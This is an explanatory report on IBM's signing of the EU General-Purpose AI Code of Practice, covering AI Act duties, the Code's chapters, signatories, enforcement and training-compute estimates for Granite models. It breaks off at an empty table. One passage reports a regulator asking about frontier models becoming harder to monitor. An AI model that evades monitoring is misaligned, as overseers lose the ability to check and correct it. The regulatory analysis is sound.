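# IBM and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

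## What the Code of Practice asks and what IBM signed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models and offer them in the European Union. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence. IBM signed in the summer of 2025. It releases the language models in its Granite family under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, change and redistribute them, and it trains them with far less computation than the most advanced models need. The AI Act places fewer requirements on openly licensed models and reserves its heaviest duties for the most advanced ones. It is therefore an open question how much signing the Code changes for Granite beyond what the Act already required of IBM.

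### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many kinds of product. Large language models are the familiar example. The Act imposes duties on the provider, the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers.

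Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models. The table follows the wording in the European Commission's *Article 53*, current to 27 July 2026, and in *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site about the Act.

| Provision | What the provider must do | Models concerned | Chapter of the Code |
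|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request | All, except openly licensed models without systemic risk | Transparency |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Give companies that build the model into their own AI systems the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits | All, except openly licensed models without systemic risk | Transparency |
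| Article 53(1)(c) | Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law | All | Copyright |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the content used for training | All | None: the AI Office supplies a separate template |
| Article 55(1) | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack | Models with systemic risk | Safety and Security |

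A signatory that carried out every measure in the Code would still have to publish the summary for its model required by Article 53(1)(d), using the AI Office's template. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) matches the Transparency chapter to points (a) and (b) and the Copyright chapter to point (c), which leaves point (d) without a chapter. The Commission's web page about the Code is less precise. It says providers can use the two chapters to demonstrate compliance with "their obligations under Article 53", which a reader could easily take to include the summary.

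The other duties in Article 53 also have some fixed content. Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents of the file that regulators can request, and Annex XII does the same for the information that goes to companies building on the model. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights reservations, which are machine-readable statements by rightsholders that nobody may mine their content for training.

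Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as risk specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, with a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. These providers must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also ensure cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure on which it runs.

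Both articles allow a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested to support the law. Under the Act, a provider that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers, but one that complies with a code is not. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. Signing therefore changes how a company proves compliance, but not its duties, which have applied to signatories and non-signatories alike since 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

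### How the Code came about

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. The European Commission then expected a finished text by May 2025, but it received and published the final version on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the text to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations.

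*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists three chairs and six vice-chairs on its title page, so nine of the 13 experts worked on the chapter that concerns the fewest companies. That chapter also contains most of the Code's measures. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counted 40 measures in the final text, which was the fourth version. Three are in the Transparency chapter, five in the Copyright chapter and 32 in Safety and Security. A company with no systemic-risk model therefore commits to less by signing than the length of the Code suggests.

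Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told IAPP that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code (*European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). He also credited parliamentarians with securing provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft.

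A finished code had no official standing until the authorities had assessed it. Article 56, as it stood before the amendments of July 2026 (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu), required the AI Office and the AI Board (made up of member state representatives) to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish their findings. They found the Code adequate. On 1 August 2025, one day before the duties took effect, the Commission confirmed it as a compliance tool, as MLex reported in *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). The assessment covered only the text of the Code, not the conduct of IBM or any other signatory.

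### The three chapters

The Transparency chapter addresses all providers and sets out a routine for meeting the documentation duties. Signatories complete a standard Model Documentation Form, which covers details such as the model's architecture, its licence, the origin of its training data, and the energy and computation used. They complete the form before placing a model on the EU market, keep it up to date and retain it for at least ten years. They also publish contact details so that the AI Office and companies building on the model can request the information, which those companies should normally receive within 14 days. The chapter encourages but does not require signatories to make the documentation public. Its commitments do not cover free and open-source models without systemic risk, which mirrors the exception in the Act.

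The Copyright chapter also addresses all providers, with no equivalent exception for open models. Signatories commit to a written copyright policy that covers how they collect material from the web, how they limit infringing output and how rightsholders can complain to them. Following the chapter does not guarantee that a company complies with copyright law. National courts and the Court of Justice of the EU ultimately decide that, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview.

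The Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its chairs and vice-chairs gave OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models of mid-2025, as an example of such a model. A signatory with a systemic-risk model writes a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it will assess risks and at what point it will regard them as unacceptable. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before release, it identifies and analyses the model's risks, decides whether they are acceptable and submits a report on the model. After release, it continues to monitor the model, gives independent evaluators access to it and reports serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure. These processes are expensive and need specialist staff. Article 55 does not require any of them from a provider without a systemic-risk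 model.

### What signing involves

A provider signs the code by filling in a Signatory Form and emailing it to the AI Office. In its published answers on the procedure, the European Commission asks for the signature of someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. Companies that do not yet have a general-purpose model but may develop one can also sign. There is no deadline, but the Commission asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025 so that the AI Office would know which signatories to expect when the duties began.

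Signing the Code is a fairly soft commitment. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as a signal that a provider intends to adhere to the Code. If a signatory does not carry out everything immediately, the AI Office will not necessarily treat it as having broken its commitments and will instead assume good faith and work with it. A signatory may withdraw at any time. A signature does not automatically carry over to a revised text. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version.

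A provider may leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of the Code for the duties that chapter covers and has to demonstrate compliance with them in some other way. A company that is not developing a systemic-risk model and does not intend to has no Article 55 duties to prove compliance with. It may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, in which case the Commission expects it to specify which of its models it will subject to the chapter's measures.

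This last rule matters because, if no Granite model carries systemic risk, IBM's signature on the safety chapter has practical effect only for the models it chose to name. A long list would mean that IBM had volunteered for much more risk management than the law requires.

### IBM on the list of signatories

IBM has been on the Commission's list of signatories since it was first published on 1 August 2025. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta, which develops the Llama models, had already refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

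The list has since grown and then shrunk. In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* showed 28 names, plus xAI in a separate note. By 1 August 2026, the day before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the Commission listed 21 plus xAI. AI Studio Delta had been added, and eight names had gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The Commission gave no reason on the page for the departures, so the list does not show whether a company withdrew or the Commission removed it. All the large developers that had signed remained. The Commission's September 2026 list has the same 21 names, including IBM's.

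It is therefore well documented that IBM signed and that it stayed while others left, but less clear which chapters it signed. The Commission marks only xAI as a partial signatory, which suggests that IBM signed all three chapters. But the missing mark is weaker evidence than it looks. On the same page, the Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers", yet it lists 21 companies without qualification, several of them small. Either many of them volunteered for a chapter they did not need, or the Commission does not mark companies that left out a chapter irrelevant to their models, and IBM's entry would look the same in both cases.

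IBM's completed Signatory Form would show whether IBM has promised to apply any safety measures to any Granite model. The Commission offers the blank form for download, but its list of signatories, which confirms that IBM signed, gives only company names. It does not include the completed forms or any models that signatories named for the safety chapter.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories also have a forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which first met on 30 January 2026. Membership is optional, and most signatories have joined, according to Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members exchange views on how to apply the Code's commitments, discuss new research and may comment on guidance the AI Office is preparing, though the Office still holds its formal public consultations. The rules call for at least one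 meeting a year.

In practice the group has met more often. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes its fourth meeting, held on 17 July 2026. The AI Office explained how data on the use of a model after release can help a provider assess systemic risk. Participants discussed clauses in safety frameworks that would let a company take more risk because a competitor had already released something potentially unsafe, and the Office insisted that such clauses were for exceptional circumstances only. The Office also went through what signatories must tell rightsholders about their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. This is relevant to any signatory that gathers training data from the web, whatever the size of its models.

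A company has to choose separately to join the Taskforce, so IBM's signature does not show that it takes part in these discussions. Whether IBM counts as a member depends on the list that the AI Office keeps in the Taskforce's Vademecum, a handbook that also contains the rules of procedure.

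## Signing in full, in part or not at all: IBM, xAI and Meta

Providers can choose which chapters of the Code to sign. IBM signed the whole Code, xAI signed part of it and Meta did not sign, although the AI Act gives them the same duties for the same kind of model. The choice affects how each company has to prove compliance, how often the AI Office is likely to question it and perhaps how large a fine it would face.

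### The legal effects of signing

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, give the fullest account of these effects. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement.

The European Commission says it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. The Act's duty to have a copyright policy, for example, is general, but a signatory can expect the AI Office to ask about the five measures in the Code's Copyright chapter and can prepare its answers. In its invitation to providers, the Commission described the benefit as "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". However, under the Code's own terms, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance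 with the Act, so the AI Office could in principle find fault with a company that had followed every measure.

A company that does not sign the Code has to report its compliance measures to the AI Office and show how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. These requests can continue throughout a model's life and cover later modifications.

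Every provider faces the same maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101*: 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the limit for companies as large as IBM and Meta. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a company for breaching its duties under the Act, ignoring a formal request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model for evaluation or failing to take a corrective measure the Commission has requested.

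Signing may lower the fine, but the two official texts differ on whether the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account. The Commission's guidelines say it "may" treat commitments that a company has implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor, while Article 101 of the AI Act says it "shall" take into account commitments made in a code of practice. The Act prevails, so the Commission has to consider these commitments, but neither text promises a reduction or says how large one would be. A company that signed and then did little could hardly expect much credit. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The guidelines clearly support the expectation of less scrutiny, but whether a signatory's fine is smaller depends on the case.

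The table compares the positions of the three companies.

| | IBM | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Signed, with no omitted chapter noted by the Commission | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | Did not sign |
| Documentation and copyright policy (Article 53) | Can rely on the Code | Must show compliance by other means | Must show compliance by other means |
| Duties for any model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Must show compliance by other means |
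| Public summary of training content | Must publish | Must publish | Must publish |
| Code commitments the Commission must consider when setting a fine | All that IBM made | Those on safety and security | None |

The European Commission also gave signatories an advantage in the first year, saying the AI Office would not reproach them for violating the Act if they were still putting the Code into practice. Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, lawyers at William Fry, questioned how voluntary the Code was when signatories received such treatment, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The US administration went further, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported.

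The advantage of signing was smaller than it sounds, because the Commission could not fine any provider before 2 August 2026 and since then can fine signatories and non-signatories alike. The Act also gives providers, whether or not they signed, until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission could also reduce the difference between signatories and non-signatories by approving the Code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply the law. That would give the Code general validity within the EU.

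### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He said it created legal uncertainties and contained measures beyond the AI Act's scope, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. He also said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

The European Commission rejects the claim about scope, saying that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. This is formally correct, since no company has to sign and the commitments refer back to the Act. The documentation commitment, for example, begins by citing the two points of Article 53(1) that it is meant to fulfil.

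Kaplan's objection still has some basis, because the Code's measures are often more specific than the legal duties they are based on. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, while the Code sets a two-day limit for incidents that affect critical infrastructure. Article 53 requires a copyright policy but does not mention complaints, and the Code adds a commitment to give rightsholders a way to complain.

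Other providers noticed such differences too. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of unnamed model providers questioned the value of a contact point for copyright complaints and pointed out that the Act does not require one. They also wanted external risk assessment to be optional, and called the access that the draft gave outside evaluators a "red line". The final Code kept a complaints channel and access for independent evaluators.

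A signatory therefore makes some promises that are not in the Act. These promises can still be reasonable, because a duty as broad as having a policy to comply with copyright law means little until someone decides what the policy should contain. A company that refuses the Code has to decide this itself.

Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason for refusing. Signing leaves some uncertainty, because adherence does not prove compliance and the courts make the final decisions on copyright. But a non-signatory faces the same courts and also has to work out which alternative measures the AI Office will accept. Signing also does not bind a company to future versions of the Code. Refusing makes more sense for a company that objects to particular measures and is confident it can defend its own.

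### xAI's partial signature

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it acknowledged that part of the Act and the Code promotes AI safety. It called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach".

xAI signed by far the longest chapter and declined the two short ones, so its choice was not the one that would save the most work. It could have signed the Transparency chapter as well and declined only the Copyright chapter. Its complaint about "other parts" of the rules may extend to transparency, but in the quoted statement xAI named only copyright.

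xAI must still meet the duties covered by the two chapters it did not sign, as the European Commission notes on its list of signatories. It has not promised to do this in the way the Code describes, but the guidelines imply that it should explain to the AI Office how its own measures meet those duties.

The Commission's list of September 2026, the latest confirmation, shows no change in either xAI's or Meta's position.

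### Signing with reservations

Companies that signed the whole Code also had complaints, some of them similar to xAI's. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said the final version was better than the early drafts but warned that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI development and use in Europe. It cited departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets. xAI also objected to the copyright rules but, unlike Google, declined to sign that chapter.

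Microsoft was milder. It said it was signing to build trust in its models, support the European AI ecosystem and demonstrate its compliance with EU law, according to CIO Dive (2025). In the same statement, Nanna-Louise Linde, its vice-president for European government affairs, said the AI Act was complex and "would benefit from simplification". She was criticising the Act, which applies to Microsoft whether or not it signs the Code. The Decoder reported that OpenAI presented the Code as a practical way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region.

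Given these statements, a signature may not mean approval. A company can think a measure goes too far and still prefer following it to designing an alternative and defending that to the AI Office.

### IBM's position

IBM does not appear to have explained publicly why it signed. Its policy page, *Positions and associations*, describes the work of its government affairs staff and does not mention the Code. It is also unclear whether IBM asked for changes to the drafts. The providers' position paper on the second draft does not name the companies behind it. IBM belongs to several industry groups, including BSA | The Software Alliance, but their comments would not settle the question because IBM says on its policy page that its views may differ from theirs.

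IBM's earlier conduct shows that it was willing to make commitments of this kind. On 25 September 2024 it signed the EU AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the AI Act before its duties applied, and it had publicly supported the Act. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, in which IBM answers a Stanford research centre's questions about its models, lists seven voluntary commitments, including the Pact, the White House AI commitments and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The list does not include the Code, although Stanford asked for all commitments to government bodies. IBM's answer is undated, so the company may have written it before signing the Code.

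IBM's signature is unsurprising given this record, but the record doesn't show why the company signed. IBM may have wanted to make its dealings with the AI Office easier, reassure its customers or influence how the Code develops. Nothing it has published shows which of these motives it had.

### What the companies had at stake

By signing, IBM probably took on much less work than a developer of the most advanced models would have. This is an inference from the Code and IBM's description of its business, and IBM has not said it.

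Stanford CRFM quotes IBM as saying that Granite focuses on small language models for lower-risk uses, and the training compute that IBM reports is well below the threshold for systemic risk. Unless IBM volunteered a model for the safety chapter, signing the Code would mainly add copyright measures for openly licensed Granite models without systemic risk. These measures elaborate a duty that IBM already has.

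The benefits for IBM may be modest too. The Code saves little paperwork for a provider with few duties to prove it has met, and the AI Office is unlikely to focus first on a maker of small models. The commercial benefit could be larger. IBM describes itself as a business-to-business company, and it already gives customers who use Granite through watsonx.ai, its commercial AI platform, some protection against intellectual property claims that users of the free open-source versions do not get. Those customers might also like to see IBM on the Commission's list of signatories.

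Signing in full commits a developer with systemic-risk models to far more work than one without them. Refusing to sign does not avoid all of that work, because Article 55 applies anyway. The extra work from signing is the difference between the Code's measures and what the company would otherwise have done to satisfy the AI Office. That difference could be considerable for Meta, while the safety chapter may add no work for IBM.

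### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures, withdraw a model from the market and impose fines. The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, concludes from them that the AI Office expects companies to have used the preceding year to prepare, which he says includes signing the Code or complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code is already the standard for non-signatories in practice.

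In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about cybersecurity, outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. She said the Commission had not sent this request to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

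Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and IBM has not been publicly confirmed as one of them. The Commission listed only 22 full and partial signatories at the time, so at least some of the 30 or more recipients had not signed. It is not known how many signatories also received the copyright request. On Virkkunen's description, the Commission selected companies by what they had failed to publish or answer, so signing would not have protected IBM if it had failed to do one or the other.

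A later case shows more directly that signatories still face scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

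Euractiv reports that a company that doesn't answer a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Uuk summarises an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on EU leaders to follow the information requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report about their own models, including how much computation they used for training.

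## Working out which duties apply to a Granite model

Granite 4.2, the newest generation of language models in IBM's Granite family, came out on 25 August 2026 in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). The release date comes from *Data Story*, in which the data-labelling company Kili Technology collects what IBM has published about the models. Kili also lists Granite models for writing code, transcribing speech, reading documents and images, searching text, forecasting time series and detecting harmful content. IBM releases all these models under the Apache 2.0 licence.

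The duties that apply to a Granite model depend on what it can do, how much computation IBM used to train it, the terms on which IBM offers it and when it first reached the EU market.

### Is it a general-purpose model?

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on whether the model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is hard to measure. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission uses a simpler indicator. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text (including computer code) or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

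IBM has published training compute figures for one Granite model, Granite 3.0 8B. It told Stanford CRFM that the final training run took 832,102 GPU-hours at a measured 6.8×10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour. That comes to 5.66×10^23 FLOP, more than five times the threshold.

For other models, an outsider can use a formula from the Commission's guidelines:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

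Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For Granite 3.0 8B, which IBM trained on 12 trillion tokens, it gives 5.76×10^23 FLOP, within 2% of IBM's own figure. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%.

IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* describes three dense models with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. In *Granite 4.2 LLMs*, Shah, Kadhe and colleagues report the same sizes and roughly the same number of training tokens for the newer generation.

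| Model | How the figure is reached | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 8B | IBM's measurement | 5.66×10^23 | 6% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 6 × 9 billion active parameters × 12 trillion tokens | 6.5×10^23 | 6% |
| Granite 4.1 and 4.2, 3B | 6 × 3 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7×10^23 | 3% |
| Granite 4.1 and 4.2, 8B | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2×10^23 | 7% |
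| Granite 4.1 and 4.2, 30B | 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7×10^24 | 27% |

All of these models took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches that threshold at about 1.1 billion parameters, so even the smallest Granite 4.2 model is well over it.

Granite 4.0 Small needs a different calculation because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. IBM says it has 32 billion parameters, of which 9 billion are active at a time, and only the active ones add to the computation. Granite 4.0 Tiny, a smaller model of the same type, is a borderline case. IBM told Stanford that Tiny has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, but did not say how many of the parameters are active at a time. Tiny would fall below the threshold if that number were less than about 1.4 billion.

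The Commission says a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently do a wide range of tasks. IBM markets its small models as capable of general work, so relying on the compute threshold alone would be unwise.

A model trained with a large amount of compute may also not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow task. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. A Granite speech model that only transcribes would be outside the rules for the same reason. Granite's forecasting models and its embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, do not generate any of the listed kinds of content.

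IBM remains the provider of a Granite model when someone else hosts it. The Commission says that a company that uploads its model to another company's repository, as IBM does with Hugging Face, still places it on the market. A customer that adapts the model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute. For Granite 4.2 8B, that threshold would be 2.4×10^23 FLOP. IBM's own supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, used about 100 billion tokens, according to Kili. By the same formula, this took about 5×10^21 FLOP for the 8B model, so a customer would have to use about 50 times as much compute to become a provider. Almost all businesses that fine-tune Granite will therefore leave the provider's duties with IBM.

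### Does it carry systemic risk?

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The training compute for Granite 4.2 30B, the largest current Granite language model, comes to 6 × 30×10^9 parameters × 15×10^12 tokens = 2.7×10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold.

This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The Commission also counts other computation towards the 10^25 threshold, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens would add less than 1% to the estimate for the 30B model. Synthetic data could add more, because IBM used other AI models to generate about a trillion tokens of code for Granite 4.2. But IBM has released that dataset, and the Commission lets providers leave out the computation used to generate publicly accessible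 synthetic data.

The largest unknown is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. IBM has not published how much data it used at each stage of this training. The 30B model would reach the threshold only if the extra training used about 7.3×10^24 FLOP, nearly three times as much as pre-training. That would be surprising, because IBM put its total computation for the whole Granite 3.0 family at 5.30×10^24 FLOP, including experiments, many of which the Commission would not count.

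IBM could still reach the threshold with a much larger model. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 111 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the largest Granite 4.2 model. IBM would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model would reach the threshold. It could know this before training starts, because companies plan their computing use in advance.

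IBM could then argue that its model was not among the most advanced and so did not present systemic risk. It would have to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make an otherwise risky model safe enough to fall outside the category. The extra duties would apply while the Commission considered the case.

If a Granite model had systemic risk, all the measures in the Safety and Security chapter would apply, from a risk framework to incident reporting. IBM would also lose its open-licence exemption from the documentation duties.

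The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. IBM would have to comply as soon as the Commission informed it of the decision and could ask for a reassessment only after six months. Current Granite models are unlikely to be designated because they would be compared with the most advanced models, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. On these figures, Article 55 does not apply to any Granite language model in the table.

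### Does the open-source exemption apply?

Article 53(2) exempts providers of openly licensed models without systemic risk from the two documentation duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b). Under Article 54(6), a provider based outside the EU, such as IBM, also does not have to appoint a representative in the EU for these models.

The copyright policy and the public summary of training content remain compulsory. The Commission reasons that publishing a model's weights (its learned parameters) reveals a good deal about the model, but not necessarily what data it was trained on or how the developer dealt with copyright. IBM may write one copyright policy for all its models but must prepare a summary for each general-purpose model it places on the market.

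To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. Apache 2.0 does this. It requires users to keep certain notices, but the Commission allows licences to require credit. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires companies to get separate permission once their products pass a certain number of users.

The provider must also publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. IBM publishes much of this. Its article on Granite 4.1, for example, includes the architecture of each size, benchmark results and sample code for running the 30B model.

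The payment condition needs the most care because IBM also offers Granite through its commercial watsonx.ai platform. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution "without monetisation". Under the guidelines, a provider monetises a model if it charges for commercial use, requires users to buy support before they can have access, or hosts the model only on its own paid platform. Optional paid services and premium versions with extra features do not count, as long as the model itself remains freely available.

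Granite 4.0 passes this test. IBM offers it on watsonx.ai and on other platforms, including Hugging Face and Ollama, and Kili lists the same outlets for the whole Granite family. IBM also protects watsonx.ai customers against intellectual property claims, but this too looks like an optional service, since nobody needs it to download or run the model.

The open-source exemption would not cover a Granite model that IBM offered only on watsonx.ai. IBM could also lose the exemption if it required people to hand over personal data to get a model, unless it used the data strictly for security. Anyone checking whether a Granite model is exempt should therefore look for a free download as well as an Apache licence.

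The Code's Transparency chapter has the same exception, so signing the Code does not commit IBM to filling in the Model Documentation Form for Granite 4.2 or any other exempt model.

The form would matter if a model lost the exemption. IBM would then have to document the model for the AI Office and give companies building on it information such as its intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements. The Act would require this documentation even if IBM had not signed the Code, but the Code would supply the format and procedure. IBM already publishes much of the technical information, so the extra work would probably be modest.

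### When did IBM release it?

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, which include Granite 3.3. Granite 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 came later, so IBM has had to meet the duties for them from release. Hugging Face's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* is dated 29 April 2026, four months before Granite 4.2 came out.

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so a new version number does not necessarily mean a new model in the legal sense. IBM could therefore fine-tune Granite 3.3 and keep the 2027 deadline, but a model from a new pre-training run would not keep that deadline just because IBM gave it an old name. IBM says it trained Granite 4.1 from scratch, and Shah and colleagues say the same of Granite 4.2, so an older model's 2027 deadline does not carry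 over to either.

The Commission also does not expect a provider to retrain older models, or make them unlearn material, where this is impossible or where finding the necessary information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify any resulting gap in its copyright policy and public summary. IBM could therefore publish an incomplete summary for Granite 3.3 in 2027 and still comply, provided it disclosed and justified what was missing.

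The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes do not give Granite more time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in certain sensitive areas or regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It changed other parts of Article 111, which contains the transition rules, but not the paragraph on general-purpose models. The amended text of *Article 111* on euaiact.com, an independent reference site, still gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for models released before August 2025.

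The table shows how the four tests apply to Granite's language models and to two hypothetical ones, assuming each existing model is free to download.

| Model | Documentation, Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | Copyright policy and public summary, Article 53(1)(c) and (d) | Systemic-risk duties, Article 55 | Date from which IBM must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 8B and Granite 3.3 | Exempt | Required | None | 2 August 2027 |
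| Granite 4.0 Small | Exempt | Required | None | Release |
| Granite 4.0 Tiny | Exempt | Required if it counts as general-purpose | None | Release |
| Granite 4.1 and 4.2, all three sizes | Exempt | Required | None | Release |
| A future general-purpose Granite offered only on watsonx.ai, below 10^25 FLOP | Required | Required | None, unless the Commission designates it | Release |
| A future Granite above 10^25 FLOP | Required | Required | Required, unless the Commission accepts that it presents no systemic risk | Release; notification and risk duties can start earlier |

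## Checking Granite against the copyright rules and the training-data summary

The open-source exemption leaves IBM with two duties for Granite: a policy for complying with EU copyright law and a public summary of the content it used for training. The Code covers only the copyright policy, in five measures.

Most of what IBM has disclosed about Granite's training data is in its answers to Stanford CRFM for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Those answers are mainly about Granite 3, so they are a better guide to IBM's general practices than to the data behind Granite 4.2.

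### The five copyright measures

| Measure | What a signatory commits to | What IBM has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
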